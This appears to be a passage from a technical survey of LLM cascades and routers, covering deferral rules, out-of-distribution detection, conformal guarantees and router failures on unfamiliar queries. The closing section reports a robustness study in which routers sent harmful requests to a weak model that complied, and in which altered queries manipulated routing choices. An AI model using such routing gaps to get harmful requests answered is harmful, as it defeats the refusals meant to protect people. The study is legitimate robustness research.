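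The assumption can also fail in the other direction, when most of the flagged foreign queries are garbled text or questions that both models get wrong. Deferring them then gains little. An operator can check by running both models on a labeled sample of flagged queries and comparing their accuracy.

### When the expert's confidence is enough

The simplest cascade defers when the expert's confidence falls below a cutoff, regardless of how well the generalist would do. Jitkrittum and colleagues showed that a cutoff on $p_E$ matches the best rule at every deferral rate if sorting queries by $p_E$ gives the same order as sorting them by $p_E-p_G$. The two orders are always the same if the generalist is equally reliable on every query.

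A cutoff on the expert's confidence can fail when the generalist's accuracy also varies between questions. Suppose the expert has a 50% chance of answering one question correctly and the generalist has a 90% chance, while on a second question their chances are 40% and 45%. The cutoff defers the second question first because the expert is less likely to get it right. This gains 5 percentage points, although deferring the first question would gain 40.

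This happens most easily when the second model in the cascade is a specialist that is excellent on some inputs and poor on the rest. Trying experts first and falling back to a generalist is the more favorable order. In the worked example, the generalist's accuracy differs by only 5 points between home and foreign queries.

Noisy labels cause a different failure, because on some inputs no model can do better than chance. In a law firm's system, one such input might be "Is my contract fair?" with no contract attached. The expert's confidence should be low, but sending the query to the generalist is a waste because its answer would also be a guess.

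Distribution shift is the failure that matters most for foreign queries. The result concerns the expert's true probability of being right, but the system has only the expert's own estimate. When the expert answers a drug question overconfidently, its estimate stays high while the true probability falls. Confidence alone therefore works best on the queries where an OOD detector is least necessary.

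To fix this, Jitkrittum and colleagues trained a small extra model to decide when to defer. A developer runs both models on labeled questions and records +1 where only the second model is right, −1 where only the first is right, and 0 otherwise. The extra model learns to predict this number, and the system hands the query to the second model when the prediction exceeds $c$. The researchers report large improvements over confidence cutoffs in all three failure cases, though they tested classifiers rather than models that write answers.

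### Combining doubt about the answer with doubt about the query

A system can also combine the expert's confidence with an OOD score. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derived the best way to do this for a classifier that rejects inputs. Let $c_{\text{in}}$ be the price of rejecting an in-distribution query, $c_{\text{out}}$ the price of answering a foreign one, and $w=1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}}$ the price of answering an in-distribution query wrongly. Write $\hat p(x)$ for the probability of the most likely answer if the query is in-distribution. For a given $x$, rejecting costs $c_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}}(x)$, and answering costs $w\,(1-\hat p(x))\,p_{\text{in}}(x)+c_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}}(x)$. Dividing both by $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ shows that the system should reject when

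$$w\,\bigl(1-\hat p(x)\bigr)+c_{\text{out}}\,\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}>c_{\text{in}}.$$

With $c_{\text{out}}=0$ this is Chow's rule. With $w=0$ it is the likelihood-ratio test from the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The rule adds the two kinds of doubt together, so a query can fail on their sum even if it passes on each. Here are four invented cases with $c_{\text{in}}=0.2$, $c_{\text{out}}=0.1$ and $w=0.7$:

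| Query | Doubt about the answer, $1-\hat p$ | $p_{\text{out}}/p_{\text{in}}$ | Left side | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract question | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.045 | keep |
| Difficult legal question | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.290 | reject |
| Dumpling recipe | 0.05 | 20 | 2.035 | reject |
| Methotrexate question | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.220 | reject |

The methotrexate question contributes 0.14 from the first term and 0.08 from the second, and neither is above 0.2.

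Narasimhan and colleagues also proved that a cutoff on confidence alone can be arbitrarily bad at rejecting inputs from unknown classes. In their example, the known classes are equally likely for every input, so the highest probability is always the same and can't be used to distinguish inputs from known and unknown classes.

They give two ways to apply the rule and test both on images. One combines any existing confidence score with any existing OOD score and needs only in-distribution data. The other also learns from an unlabeled mixture of in-distribution and OOD inputs, such as an operator's log of live queries.

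Their rule charges a fixed price for rejecting a familiar query, so it leaves out how good the fallback is. That can matter a great deal, as when SmolLM gained 26 points with one fallback and 3 with another. One way to bring the generalist back in is to use the OOD score to discount the expert's confidence. If $q$ is the probability that the query is foreign, the accuracies in the worked example give

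$$p_E(x)\approx(1-q)\,\hat p(x)+0.30\,q,\qquad p_G(x)\approx0.75\,(1-q)+0.70\,q.$$

When $q=0.1$, an expert that is 95% confident has a discounted probability of 0.885, above the generalist's 0.745. When $q=0.5$, the expert's probability drops to 0.625, below the generalist's 0.725, so the system should defer despite the expert's high confidence. This approximation treats all foreign queries as equally hard. It also requires converting the OOD score into a probability, and to do that the operator needs some idea of how common foreign queries are.

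### Tuning a small model so that it defers well

The methods above leave the expert as it is. Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What I Don't Know*, instead fine-tune the first model so that its confidence becomes a better signal. Their loss, Gatekeeper, treats right and wrong predictions differently:

$$\mathcal L=\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{correct}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L_{\text{incorrect}}.$$

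When the model predicts the right token, $\mathcal L_{\text{correct}}$ is the ordinary training loss, which raises that token's probability. When it predicts a wrong one, $\mathcal L_{\text{incorrect}}$ pushes the distribution toward giving every token the same probability. This trains the model to be unsure about its mistakes rather than to correct them. At query time, the system hands the query to the generalist if the average token entropy is high.

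Gatekeeper scores deferral by how much of the possible improvement over random deferral a system achieves, so 0 is no better than random and 1 is ideal. With Gemma 2B deferring to Gemma 7B, Gatekeeper improved this score sevenfold on the easy part of ARC, a set of school science questions, and tenfold on the hard part. Since the score can't exceed 1, the untuned model scored at most 0.1 on the hard part. Deferring based on its token entropy was barely better than deferring at random, so the tenfold gain is less impressive than it sounds. Prompting the model to answer "N" when unsure didn't reliably help.

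Lowering $\alpha$ improves deferral but makes the small model less accurate. Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026), in *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, found an extreme case when they trained Gatekeeper on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With $\alpha=0.1$ the deferral score was 0.861, the highest in the test, but at the fixed confidence cutoff of 0.7 the cascade was only 58.4% accurate, while the small model alone reached 75.2%. With $\alpha=0.9$ the deferral score fell to 0.686, but the cascade was 92.2% accurate. The deferral score averages over all possible cutoffs, so a developer also has to check accuracy at the cutoff the system will use.

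Rabanser and colleagues also assume in Gatekeeper that the small model is strictly weaker, so that it makes every mistake the large model makes. Deferring every query would then be the most accurate policy, and the only reason not to would be the cost of running the large model. This assumption doesn't fit domain experts. In the worked example, deferring everything lowers accuracy from 78% to 74% because the expert is better in its own field. A law expert tuned with Gatekeeper would learn to give low confidence on hard legal questions, including those that the generalist is even less likely to get right.

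### Learning to defer

Learning to defer means training the router on the loss assigned to each model's answer, so that it compares the models directly. *Optimal Query Allocation in Extractive QA with LLMs* (Montreuil, Yeo and colleagues, 2024) applies this to questions whose answer is an exact phrase in a given passage. Unlike in the system discussed so far, the default model is the generalist, Llama-3.2-1B, which is small and could run on a phone. It can defer to two specialists in this task, ALBERT-Base and the larger ALBERT-XXL. The router is a separate network of 4.39 million parameters.

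If the default model answers, the cost is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. For specialist $j$, the cost is

$$c_j=\alpha_j\,\mathbf 1[\text{wrong}]+\beta_j,$$

where $\alpha_j$ sets the penalty for an error and $\beta_j$ is the price of a call. The best policy sends each query to the model with the lowest expected cost, which is the deferral rule again with more than two candidates.

A router can't learn this by minimizing the cost directly, because the cost jumps whenever the choice changes and gives gradient descent nothing to follow. Montreuil and colleagues replace it with the smooth loss

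$$-\sum_j\tau_j\log r_j(x),\qquad \tau_j=\sum_{k\ne j}c_k,$$

where $r_j(x)$ is the probability that the router gives to model $j$. The weight $\tau_j$ is the total cost of the other models. Suppose Llama is wrong, at a cost of 1, and both specialists are right, at a cost of 0.1 for ALBERT-Base and 0.3 for ALBERT-XXL. The weights are 0.4, 1.3 and 1.1, so the loss favors ALBERT-Base, the cheapest model with a right answer.

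Minimizing the loss leads to the best policy because the loss is lowest when each $r_j$ is proportional to the expected value of $\tau_j$. Since $\tau_j$ is the total cost of all the models minus $c_j$, the model with the highest $r_j$ has the lowest expected cost. The full proof bounds the extra cost of a router that hasn't reached the minimum. It covers only queries from the same distribution as the training data, so the bound may not hold for queries from outside it.

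In their tests, the system matched a Llama model with 8 billion parameters using at most a quarter of the computation per unit of accuracy. The comparison with other routers is less convincing. With ALBERT-Base deferring to ALBERT-XXL and each call to ALBERT-XXL priced at 0.25, the learned router scored 12.16 on accuracy per unit of cost, and the three existing routers scored about 3.36. But sending every question to ALBERT-XXL gives 84.2% accuracy, and 84.2 divided by 25 is 3.37. The existing routers' scores are therefore what one would expect if they sent everything to the expensive model regardless of its price.

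In Co-LLM, which MIT researchers presented in 2024, a generalist writes the answer, and a learned switch decides at each token whether an expert should supply the next one (Shipps, *Enhancing LLM collaboration for smarter, more efficient solutions*). In one example, the generalist alone computed $a^3\cdot a^2$ for $a=5$ as 125. Together with Llemma, a mathematics model, it reached the right answer, 3,125.

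Starting with the generalist makes out-of-domain queries less risky, because a query such as a request for a recipe stays with the generalist unless the switch calls an expert by mistake. But when the second model is a specialist, the first model's confidence is a poor guide to when to call it. Co-LLM avoids this problem by training its switch on domain data to learn where the expert does better.

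### A dialogue system that defers only uncertain queries

In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025) tested deferral from a classifier that their company, Telepathy Labs, runs for tens of thousands of user interactions a day. The classifier, a small DistilBERT model, assigns each message to an intent such as booking an appointment. A distance-like score then measures how badly a combination of stored training examples reconstructs the message's embedding. If the score exceeds a threshold, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8B) reads descriptions of the classifier's three most likely intents and either picks one or labels the message out of scope.

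Llama was trained to recognize out-of-scope messages without any real examples of them. Each training message was used to make two examples. In one, the right intent was among the three candidates. In the other, all three candidates were wrong and the correct label was "out of scope". Five training messages per intent were enough.

These are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. The public average covers three sets of real chatbot messages, and the company's set has 6,492 messages.

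| Share of messages sent to Llama | Fine-tuned, public average | Fine-tuned, company data | Not fine-tuned, company data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.722 | 0.852 | 0.831 |
| Moderate | 0.752 | 0.857 | 0.826 |
| High | 0.761 | 0.853 | 0.790 |
| All | 0.757 | 0.850 | 0.748 |

Sending only some messages to the fine-tuned Llama worked slightly better than sending it all of them, because the small classifier was right on some messages that Llama got wrong. The untuned Llama was worse than the classifier on much of the company's traffic, so sending it more messages lowered the score from 0.831 to 0.748 (last column).

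The threshold mostly sent the right messages to Llama. Depending on its setting, it sent 70% to 96% of the out-of-scope messages in one public dataset, 84% to 98% in another and 79% to 98% in the third. Using the same score, it also sent 40% to 97% of the in-scope messages that the classifier had mislabeled.

On one public set, PowerPlay11, an earlier method with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 0.739, higher than the new system's 0.710. About 68% of that set's test messages are out of scope, which favors systems that reject many messages. The earlier method caught 95.0% of the out-of-scope messages but labeled only 41.1% of the in-scope ones correctly. The new system caught 74.8% of the out-of-scope messages and labeled 55.7% of the in-scope ones correctly.

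The results don't show whether a generalist would write a better answer than an expert, because Llama only chooses a label. Even when every message went to the fine-tuned Llama, only about half of the company messages it labeled out of scope were actually out of scope.

### Setting a threshold without foreign queries

An operator usually has plenty of queries from an expert's own domain but few from outside it. The in-domain queries are enough to control the false-alarm rate, which is the share of them sent to the generalist by mistake. For a legal expert, the operator scores legal questions that the expert wasn't trained on and sets the threshold so that only 5%, say, score above it. The share of out-of-domain queries that this threshold catches remains unknown.

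Comparing the flag rates on held-out and live queries gives an estimate, without labels, of the share of live queries that are not legal questions. Suppose the threshold flags 5% of held-out legal questions but 12% of live queries. If the detector caught every non-legal query, their share would be $(0.12-0.05)/(1-0.05)$, or 7.4%. If it missed some, their share would be larger. The estimate is valid only if the live legal questions still resemble the held-out ones.

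Conformal methods choose the percentile so that the chance of a false alarm is guaranteed to be at most $\alpha$. With $n$ held-out scores, the threshold is the score at position $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$ in ascending order. For $n=199$ and $\alpha=0.05$, this is the 190th score. If a new home query is exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that every ordering of the 200 queries is equally likely, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200. It exceeds the threshold only if it has one of the top ten ranks, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. This bound holds even for a score that cannot distinguish home queries from OOD ones.

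The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over possible held-out sets. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) points out that conformal guarantees of this type can fail often in single deployments. With 199 held-out questions, the false-alarm rate has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points around 5%, so one operator may get 4% and another 7%.

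### Guarantees for whole cascades

Dou, Lian and Li (2026), in *Conformal Cascade*, extend the idea from false alarms to wrong answers. Each model answers a multiple-choice question 16 times, and each option's score is one minus its share of the answers. The system keeps every option whose score is at or below a conformal threshold. If exactly one option remains, the system accepts it. Otherwise, the system defers to the next model.

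Suppose the answers are ten A, four B, one C and one D. The scores for A and B are 0.375 and 0.75. With a threshold of 0.50, only A remains, so the system accepts it. With a threshold of 0.80, both A and B remain, so the system defers.

At each of the $K$ models, the right option is missing from the set with probability at most $\alpha$. A wrong answer can be accepted at a model only if the right option is missing there, so the chance of accepting a wrong answer anywhere is at most $K\alpha$, or 20% for two models with $\alpha=0.10$. On eight benchmarks with Llama models, the measured miss rate was between 0% and 13%.

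Some of the lowest miss rates are less useful than they look. On MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, the miss rate was 0%, but the small model's typical set contained all ten options and the system never accepted its answer. The guarantee also doesn't apply when the last model's set has several options and the system has to return one. Dou and colleagues report better accuracy than simpler cascades in 49 of 72 comparisons, but they chose the settings for both methods on the test questions.

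A bound on accepted errors can also hide a bad model. In *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that accepts 10 of 100 queries and gets two wrong, which adds only 2 percentage points to the system's error even though 20% of the model's answers are wrong. They divide the total error budget among the models and check each one on separate data, which shows where a cascade fails. However, their main results use a budget of 45%, which allows wrong answers to almost half of all queries.

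Another group of methods calls several models and guarantees, up to a chosen error rate, that at least one of them is right. *RACER* (2026) adds this guarantee to existing routers. *CopRoute* (Kasa, Kasa and Gupta, 2026) reduces the number of calls by adding models that succeed where the earlier ones fail. With a 5% target and 99 labeled queries, the chosen models may all be wrong on at most four of those queries. If no setting achieves this, the method returns "non-certified" instead of a policy. CopRoute needed the fewest calls on nine of ten datasets at the 5% target. But a user wants one answer, and the guarantee doesn't cover picking the right one from the set.

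### Why the guarantees lapse when traffic shifts

All these guarantees require new queries to be exchangeable with the calibration queries. Foreign queries aren't exchangeable with legal questions, so calibrating a threshold on legal questions doesn't guarantee how many foreign queries it will catch. The law expert might answer the methotrexate question the same way 16 times, and Conformal Cascade would then accept the answer.

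Including foreign queries in the calibration set helps only while their share of traffic stays the same. If the worked example used a weaker detector that caught only 20% of foreign queries, the expert's wrong answers to unflagged queries would make up 9.9% of all traffic when 2% of traffic is foreign, just within a 10% limit. With the same models and threshold, they would make up 18.4% if the foreign share rose to 20%. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that shifted traffic requires recalibration, but they didn't test this.

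The deferral rate is not a reliable sign of such a shift. When Mitra and colleagues gradually degraded CIFAR-10 images, their cascade's accuracy fell from 92% to between 80% and 85%, but its deferral rate also fell, from 50.5% to between 34% and 39%, because the small model became more confident as its input got worse. The cascade used image classifiers, not language models.

### What can be learned from home queries alone

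A better training method can't remove this problem entirely. Fang, Li and Liu (2024) studied it using PAC (probably approximately correct) learning theory in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which builds on a 2022 paper by Fang and colleagues. In this theory, a problem is learnable if some algorithm, given enough data, gets as close as desired to the best possible detector with high probability. They found a condition that every learnable OOD problem must meet and proved that several settings violate it.

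Suppose 10% of a law expert's home queries are about drug doses in lawsuits. If foreign users ask only for recipes, the detector should accept every dose question. If they ask only about drug doses, in words that the lawyers also use, accepting those questions lets all the foreign traffic through. The fine-tuning data are identical in both cases, so any algorithm that sees only those data produces the same detector in both. That detector can't be the best one for each case, however many legal questions the algorithm trains on.

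Fang and colleagues add that the conditions behind their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice. If foreign queries never resemble home queries, for example, the two worlds above can't both occur. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) also reaches a less pessimistic result by relaxing the definition of learnability. The stricter, uniform definition requires a single amount of data that is enough in every permitted case. If the amount can vary by case, several of the negative results become positive, but an operator still doesn't know how many legal questions are enough.

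An operator can get some of the missing information about foreign queries by regularly drawing a random sample of live queries, including ones the detector didn't flag, and having both the expert and the generalist answer them. Grading a few hundred pairs of answers would give rough estimates of the foreign share and of both models' accuracy, which the deferral rule requires.

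## How routers fail on kinds of query they were not trained on

Grading a sample of live traffic shows how often the expert and the generalist are right, but a router has to estimate how likely each is to be right on a particular query before any model has answered it. Learned routers base these estimates on records of how each model did on past queries. On kinds of query missing from those records, most routers tested so far are no more accurate than sending every query to one strong model, and some are much less accurate.

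### How a router predicts quality and cost

A developer usually starts by running every model on a set of training queries. The results form a table with one row per query and one column per model. Each cell holds a score $r(x,m)$ between 0 and 1 for model $m$'s answer to query $x$, and the cost $c(x,m)$ of producing it. The router learns to predict both numbers from the query's text, then picks the model with the highest value of

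$$\hat r(x,m)-\lambda\,\hat c(x,m),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much quality the operator would give up to save a dollar. This is the deferral rule again, with predictions in place of the true chances.

The simplest predictor uses nearest neighbors. It finds the $k$ training queries whose embeddings are most similar to the new query's and averages their recorded scores:

$$\hat r(x,m)=\frac1k\sum_{x_i\in N_k(x)}r(x_i,m).$$

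Other routers are linear formulas or small neural networks fitted to the same table, or language models such as BERT fine-tuned on it. Whatever the method, the router is fitted to a limited set of queries, so some queries are out-of-distribution for the router too.

Suppose the 100 nearest neighbors of the methotrexate question are all about lawsuits. The law expert answered 90 of them correctly and the generalist answered 75, so the router predicts 0.90 and 0.75 and picks the law expert. If the true chances are 0.30 and 0.70, as for the foreign queries in the earlier worked example, this choice makes a correct answer 40 percentage points less likely. The error can't be detected from the prediction, because the router averages the 100 neighbors the same way whether they are close or far away.

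More accurate predictions don't always lead to better choices. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove this in *RLCascadeRouter* with two options whose true values are 0.10 and 0. Predicting −0.10 and 0 gives a total squared error of 0.04 but reverses the choice. Predicting 0.25 and 0.15 gives a larger error, 0.045, but leads to the right choice. The wrong choice loses only 0.10 here, but on unfamiliar queries the errors can be large enough to reverse choices between options whose true values are far apart.

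### Three unseen tasks

In *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained routers on five tasks: school mathematics, MMLU, science questions, pronoun puzzles and the factual questions of Natural Questions. They then tested the routers on three other tasks: MBPP (writing short Python programs), HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) and HotpotQA (factual questions that require combining several facts).

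Their own router, BARP, learns from less information than the two it competes with. RouterDC and GraphRouter need every model's score on every training query. BARP uses only the result of the model it chose, which is all that a live system would normally record. The reward for a choice is

$$w_q\,q-w_c\min(c/\tau,1),$$

where $q$ is the answer's score, $c$ is its cost and $\tau$ is a cap on the cost. The operator sets the weights $w_q$ and $w_c$, which sum to one. Training makes the router more likely to repeat choices with above-average rewards.

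These are the scores in percent:

| Policy | Five familiar tasks | MBPP | HellaSwag | HotpotQA | Average of the unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the smallest model | 34.54 | 34.43 | 25.48 | 27.49 | 29.14 |
| RouterDC | 63.68 | 39.06 | 69.60 | 25.00 | 44.55 |
| GraphRouter | 65.42 | 64.29 | 70.87 | 22.20 | 52.45 |
| Always the largest model | 70.87 | 68.62 | 83.96 | 40.93 | 64.50 |
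| BARP | 73.57 | 68.24 | 83.72 | 46.29 | 66.08 |

The unseen tasks were harder for the largest model too, so the fair way to judge each router is by how far it scored below that model. RouterDC was 7 points behind on familiar tasks and 20 points behind on unseen ones. GraphRouter's gap grew from 5 points to 12. On HotpotQA, both routers scored lower than always using the smallest model.

BARP's lead over the largest model on unseen tasks comes entirely from HotpotQA. It was slightly behind on the other two. HotpotQA is also the unseen task most similar to one in the training set, Natural Questions, since both have short factual answers. BARP's biggest lead on the familiar tasks was on Natural Questions, 43.01% to 29.15%. The result therefore shows that what BARP learned about which models do well on factual questions carried over to more factual questions, a much smaller shift than from exams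 to Python.

BARP still did far better than the other two routers, and across all eight tasks its answers cost about one seventh as much as the largest model's. But BARP would also be expected to get near-equal scores on MBPP and HellaSwag if it sent most queries to one strong but cheaper model. That would save money without showing that the router could tell unfamiliar queries apart.

### Neighbors that mislead

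In *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026) studied why routers fail on new tasks. They used two large sets of recorded results. RouterBench has 34,771 queries from seven benchmarks, with scores and costs for 11 models, and SPROUT has 43,887 queries from six benchmarks, with 13 models. They left out one benchmark at a time, trained each router on the rest, and tested it on the missing one.

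A nearest-neighbor router works well on familiar benchmarks because queries with similar embeddings usually come from the same benchmark. On RouterBench, 95.5% of a query's 100 nearest neighbors came from its own benchmark, and on SPROUT 97.3% did. The router is therefore close to a lookup table that identifies the benchmark and picks the model that did best on it. Torti and colleagues tested such a table and found it competitive with much more elaborate routers.

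When the query's own benchmark was missing, a single other benchmark supplied, on average, 78.4% of its neighbors on RouterBench and 84.1% on SPROUT. That benchmark was rarely the one whose results would have best predicted which model to use. The embedding model, GTE, places texts with similar meanings near each other, but two queries on the same topic can need different models.

One cause is that queries with similar meanings can need different answer formats. For example, a request to work out an algebra problem in full needs a longer and more expensive answer than a multiple-choice question about algebra. On RouterBench, 76.4% of a held-out query's neighbors had the same format as the query (multiple-choice or free-form), compared with only 58.9% on SPROUT.

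Torti and colleagues then replaced the embedding with the last token's vector from layer 21 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, without letting that model generate anything. The format now matched for 99.9% of neighbors on RouterBench and 90.2% on SPROUT. The table gives the average of score minus cost penalty over 13 values of $\lambda$, always on held-out benchmarks:

| Policy | RouterBench, embedding | RouterBench, layer 21 | SPROUT, embedding | SPROUT, layer 21 |
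|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.6618 | 0.6618 | 0.7575 | 0.7575 |
| 100 nearest neighbors | 0.6615 | 0.7007 | 0.7529 | 0.7731 |
| Ridge regression | 0.6796 | 0.6902 | 0.7674 | 0.7712 |
| Family Adaptation | 0.7006 | 0.7157 | 0.7603 | 0.7767 |

With the ordinary embedding, the nearest-neighbor router did slightly worse than always using one model. With the new vectors, it beat that baseline on both RouterBench and SPROUT. Torti and colleagues chose layer 21 after exploring RouterBench, so SPROUT is the less biased test, and the gain there was about half as large.

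Matching formats explains only part of the improvement. Keeping the old embedding but allowing only neighbors with the query's own answer format raised the result to 0.6974 on RouterBench, close to the layer-21 figure. On SPROUT, the result reached only 0.7584.

Family Adaptation, their other remedy, blends evidence from several benchmarks instead of relying on the nearest one. A classifier estimates the probability $p(f\mid x)$ that query $x$ belongs to each training benchmark $f$, and the router computes

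$$\hat u(x,m)=\sum_f p(f\mid x)\,\bigl(\bar r_{fm}-\lambda\,\bar c_{fm}\bigr),$$

where $\bar r_{fm}$ and $\bar c_{fm}$ are model $m$'s average score and cost on that benchmark.

This suits a system with a fallback. Suppose the classifier gives the methotrexate question a weight of 0.55 for law and 0.45 for medicine. Suppose also that each expert is right on 90% of queries in its own field and 30% in the other, while the generalist is right on 75% in both. Ignoring cost, the estimated chance of a correct answer is 0.55 × 0.90 + 0.45 × 0.30 = 0.63 for the law expert, 0.57 for the medicine expert and 0.75 for the generalist, so the generalist answers. If the classifier confidently mistook the recipe for a law question, the system would still send it to the law expert.

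All of these gains depend on taking the models' cost into account. With $\lambda=0$, so that only quality counts, no router in the study beat the best single model on held-out benchmarks. Much of the improvement on RouterBench came from better cost prediction. Replacing only the cost estimates with those from layer 21 raised the nearest-neighbor result to 0.6965, compared with 0.6754 for replacing only the score estimates. On SPROUT, replacing only the score estimates gave the higher result, 0.7709 compared with 0.7560 for replacing only the cost estimates.

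To beat the best model on quality, a router has to find queries that the best model gets wrong and a usually weaker model gets right. Torti and colleagues point out that some of these cases may be luck, because each model answered each query only once. The pools also consisted largely of general-purpose models. Routing to a law expert that is truly better than the generalist could gain more, but only on legal questions, where the router has training data.

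### A new dataset and a new domain

How far a query lies from the router's training data should matter too. *SeLMRoute* (Perifanis, Pavlidis and Symeonidis, 2026) tested two distances on a benchmark of 11,481 queries from 15 datasets, with 20 small models for the router to choose from. One test held out a single dataset, so a router that had never trained on a particular mathematics exam could still have trained on other mathematics. The other held out a whole domain, such as all the mathematics datasets.

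SeLMRoute replaces the embedding with the answers to 16 questions about the query. Another model estimates, for example, whether the task needs code, how many constraints it has and how exact the answer must be. The router receives the probabilities of these answers as 40 numbers. Perifanis and colleagues also gave the same prediction method three other kinds of input. These are the average accuracies:

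| What the router receives | Familiar datasets | New dataset | New domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to the 16 questions | 72.08% | 67.02% | 65.66% |
| GTE embedding | 71.16% | 67.29% | 67.31% |
| Word weights | 70.87% | 66.68% | 65.62% |
| Domain label only | 71.08% | 65.94% | 65.64% |

Qwen3-8B, the best single model, scored 69.23% when used for all queries. Every router beat it on familiar datasets but scored below it in both held-out tests. The paper doesn't make this comparison, which slightly favors Qwen3-8B because it was chosen as the best of the 20 models on the full benchmark, including the data held out from the routers.

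The router in the last row receives only a domain label, so it has to treat all queries in a domain alike, and it has never trained on the label of a new domain. It scored 65.64% in a new domain, while the router with 16 detailed answers about each query scored 65.66%, so the detail added almost nothing. Perifanis and colleagues explain that the answers can correctly indicate that a query needs mathematics and exactness, but the training data contain no evidence about which model is good at that combination. The GTE embedding scored about 1.7 points higher in a new domain.

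One safeguard is to make the router reject queries when its uncertainty is high. They tested this using the average entropy of the answers to the 16 questions. On familiar data, this entropy ranked the router's mistakes slightly better than the gap between its top predictions did. They then applied a cutoff set on familiar data to the held-out domains. The cutoff rejected about 3% of queries and raised accuracy from 65.32% to 65.38%, well within the noise. A query can have low entropy because it is easy to describe, yet still be of a kind on which nobody has tested the models.

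### Collapsing onto one model

Some routers stop distinguishing between queries. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) studied models from 2 to 70 billion parameters. The smallest, Gemma-4-E2B, was the right choice for 79.3% of test queries from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. Three versions of a learned router all reached 79.3% accuracy by choosing it almost every time. Removing the query-length features, or keeping only those, changed nothing, so the paper concludes that the router's decisions didn't depend on the features.

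This default did limited damage on Alpaca's everyday instructions but much more on MMLU and on MedQA's medical exam questions. On Alpaca, the collapsed router got 78.7% right, while an ideal router that always picked a successful model would have got 86.6%. The corresponding figures were 54.1% and about 82.1% on MMLU, and 39.2% and about 83.3% on MedQA.

However, lucky guesses inflate the ideal router's score on multiple-choice tests. If four models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right on 68% of questions, and an ideal router would get credit for all of them. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* also gives a much lower total loss of 13 to 17 points on knowledge-heavy tests in a calculation that allows for cut-off answers. The collapse is well established, but how much it lowers accuracy on MMLU and MedQA is still uncertain.

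A router can also collapse toward the strongest model. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, the router HybridLLM chose between GPT-5 and a cheaper Qwen model. Its scores matched GPT-5's to two decimal places on all ten benchmarks, and its total cost was 124.97, versus 124.81 for GPT-5 alone. Most likely, it sent almost every query to GPT-5. Users of such a system get good answers, but the operator pays for a router that doesn't reduce costs.

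A router for law, medicine and mathematics could collapse into always choosing the same model. If most of its training queries were legal, always choosing the law expert would score well in testing but badly on other kinds of query. An operator can detect this by checking how often the router picks each model, and by comparing its accuracy with that of always using the best single model.

*Breaking the Tie* (2026) attributes collapse to noisy training labels. Whether a model answers a given question correctly is partly chance, so a router trained on many such results may learn only which model wins most often. The proposed remedy, CASLR, groups similar queries and trains the router on each model's average performance across the group. It outperformed competing routers on mathematics, coding and reasoning benchmarks. Averaging should reduce noise for queries that resemble an existing group,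 but a query unlike all of them would still be assigned the record of a group it doesn't belong to.

### Routing by subject instead of difficulty

Routers can take shortcuts even on familiar kinds of query. In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025) tested three open-source routers that choose between GPT-4o and a weaker model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The routers had been trained on about 80,000 human votes between pairs of chatbot answers and 120,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4. Kassem and colleagues deliberately kept most test queries similar to this training data, so the results mainly reflect what the routers had learned, not how they handle unfamiliar topics.

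Many of the queries were easy, such as sums with a single operation or beginners' programming exercises. By the paper's definition, the weak model answers a simple query as well as the strong one, although that is a demanding assumption for the easy LeetCode programming problems. They also tested two commercial routers from Amazon Bedrock, which choose between a smaller and a larger model from the same company. The table gives the share of queries sent to the stronger model:

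| Router | Easy LeetCode problems | Simple arithmetic | Writing tasks | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | 99.8% | 100% | 20% | 4% |
| BERT | 100% | 98% | 45% | 8% |
| Language model | 100% | 100% | 55% | 48% |
| Bedrock, Meta models | 24% | 70% | 75% | 69.3% |
| Bedrock, Anthropic models | 7% | 64% | 70% | 10% |

The open-source routers sent nearly every programming and arithmetic question to GPT-4o, however easy it was. They had apparently learned that mathematics and code need the strong model, but not how to tell hard problems from easy ones. The abstract slightly overstates this by saying that the BERT router sends all such queries to the strong model. On the harder MT-Bench set, the router sent 75% of coding questions and 90% of mathematics questions there. The Bedrock routers used the smaller model for easy code much more often, but still sent about two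 thirds of the simple arithmetic to the larger one.

Adjusting the cutoff didn't solve the problem. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 cut the share of mathematics questions sent to the strong model from 100% to 0%, and sent more questions in other categories, such as role play, to the weak model. A single cutoff can't separate hard questions from easy ones in the same subject when the router gives them nearly the same score.

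The harmful requests show the opposite error, where queries that need the strong model go to the weak one. The matrix-factorization router sent 96% of them to Mistral-7B, which complied with all of them, while GPT-4o refused every one in its plain form. Kassem and colleagues found that 45 of 48 such requests sent to the weak model closely resembled queries in the training data. People voting on chatbot answers may have preferred the model that complied over the one that refused, which could be checked by looking at the labels. If they did, the router learned their preference correctly but should not have been trained on it.

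Deliberately altering a query can also change which model a router chooses. In the same study, alterations switched an average of 98% of queries from the weak model to the expensive one. The researchers tested no defense.

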